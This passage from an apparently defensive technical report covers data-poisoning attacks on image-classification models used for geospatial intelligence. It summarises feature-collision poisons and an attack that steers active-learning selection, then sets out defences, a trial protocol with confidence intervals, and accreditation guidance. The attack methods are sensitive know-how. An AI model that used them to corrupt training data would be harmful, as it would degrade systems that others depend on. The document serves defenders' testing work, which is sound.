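SAGE gives some support for using a separate extractor, since it found nearly all the poisons on CIFAR-10 with one. But the support is limited because that extractor was probably similar to the attacked networks. Han and colleagues used a ResNet-18 extractor trained on CIFAR-100. For the attacks, they say they followed the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the networks attacked in the CIFAR-10 tests had the same design and pre-training data. A different kind of extractor might group the poisons less neatly.

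In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) used ImageBind, a large public model, to compute features for 500 ordinary photographs and 500 altered ones. A simple classifier trained on a tenth of these images identified all the rest correctly. The test shows that one extractor can reveal edits made with another. It does not show that an extractor would reveal a collision poison, because the alterations were designed for evasion and appear to have been about three times as strong as the poisoning benchmark allows.

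A screening model is cheaper to train than a national backbone. Han and colleagues trained their extractor in about 30 minutes on one graphics card and screened 50,000 images in four minutes. A satellite version would take longer, but still far less time than a backbone. If it leaked, the owner could afford to train another, preferably with a different design and data. Screening therefore looks like the better first use of a private model, provided it detects poisoned images in a test on the defender's own data.

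### Choosing which images to label

An organisation with more images than its analysts can label may use active learning, in which analysts label the images the model classifies with the least confidence. This may help a targeted poison. In the one-feature example, the poison at 3.6 is closer to the clean threshold of 2.5 than any honest image is, so active learning would select it for labelling first.

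*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) showed that an attacker can also control image selection more broadly. The attacker knew the public feature extractor but not the head or the selection method. They made small changes to images from many different classes to give them all nearly the same features. The head then received nearly identical inputs with conflicting labels, so it remained uncertain and the selection method kept choosing more of these images.

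The attacker added 500 such examples to each of three datasets, two of photographs and one of sounds. The model selected between 83% and 100% of them, even though honest examples far outnumbered them. Accuracy on STL10, one of the photograph datasets, fell from 86% to 35% with a simple head and from 84% to 70% with a slightly larger one, even though the annotators' labels would all have been correct. Retraining the extractor stopped the attack, but Müller and Böttinger point out that active learning begins with too few labels to do this.

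A defender can reduce this risk by choosing some of the images at random and limiting how many may come from any one outside source. It can also look for groups of images that have almost identical features but different labels. Unpoisoned images should rarely fit this pattern, so the check would take little effort to run after each round of labelling. None of these measures comes from the 2021 experiments, and an attacker who needs only a few poisoned images for a targeted attack could stay under the limit for each source.

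### Testing the defender's own pipeline

A defender can test these controls by attacking a copy of its own system, which should be isolated so that test poisons can't get into the real training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues publish their benchmark's code, pre-trained networks, a sample set of poisons and the set-ups for its 100 trials. The test team should first use these to check that its software reproduces the published rates. The sample poisons suit the benchmark's small networks, so the team would then need specialists to run the same attacks against the defender's backbone.

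For each trial, the team draws a target and a wrong label at random and confirms that heads trained on clean data classify the target correctly. It then adds the poisons to the training images and trains two heads on them, one using the extractor that the attackers worked with and the other using a different one. The training images, the number of poisons and the training settings stay the same.

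The team records whether each head gives the target the attacker's label and measures the head's accuracy on clean test images. It then repeats the trial with the filter on and counts how many poisoned and how many clean images the filter removes.

The number of trials limits what the result can show. If the attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* trials, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

*[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96.

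For 22 successes in 100 trials, the interval is 0.230 ± 0.080, so the true rate could be as low as about 15% or as high as about 31%. The benchmark's black-box result for feature collision, 7 successes in 100 trials, gives a range of about 3% to 14%.

Testing both extractors on the same targets makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the attack succeeds on 22 targets with the attackers' extractor and on seven with the other, including two where it succeeds with both. Then it succeeds on 20 targets only with the attackers' extractor and on five only with the other. If the extractor made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

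### What guidance and accreditation require

In 2024, NGA launched Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), a pilot scheme to accredit image models used for geospatial intelligence (GEOINT). According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and testing. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes the aim as a new government standard for judging whether such models are robust and reliable. MeriTalk's *NGA launches new AI accreditation pilot* also lists risk management as an aim.

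By May 2025, NGA had formal criteria and a standard model card, and had accredited two models. MeriTalk (2025) reports that the criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security compliance, but doesn't mention poisoning. Security compliance might include a poisoning test, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an accredited model has passed one.

ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that NGA has since invited companies to put their models through a 90-day accreditation process. It also quotes an official who says the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models from scratch. Accredited products may therefore contain backbones from outside, and the buyer should ask which ones.

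The *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, is more explicit. It lists poisoning among the attacks to consider when an organisation selects and assesses its security controls, and it warns about AI models of unclear provenance. This guidance doesn't appear to set a pass mark for collision attacks. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines the types of poisoning, but its definitions aren't a test. A buyer who wants a pass mark can write one into the contract, stating the number of trials, the extractors to use and the highest acceptable upper limit for the success rate.

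### Signs of an inadequate test

An assessor should question a supplier's poisoning test if any of these apply:

- The report gives only average accuracy.
- The testers used only mislabelled images or backdoors with a trigger.
- The attackers worked without the defender's extractor, although anyone can download it.
- The testers chose the targets by hand, or included targets that the clean model already got wrong.
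- There were too few trials. Even zero successes in 100 leave room for a true rate of about 4%.
- The testers counted only poisons that had already worked, or never let the attackers adapt to the filter.
- The report says how many poisons the filter removed but not how many honest images it removed with them.
- The test had plenty of images of the target's class, but the real training set has only a few dozen.
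- The supplier has changed the backbone, its version or the way it fine-tunes the model since the test.
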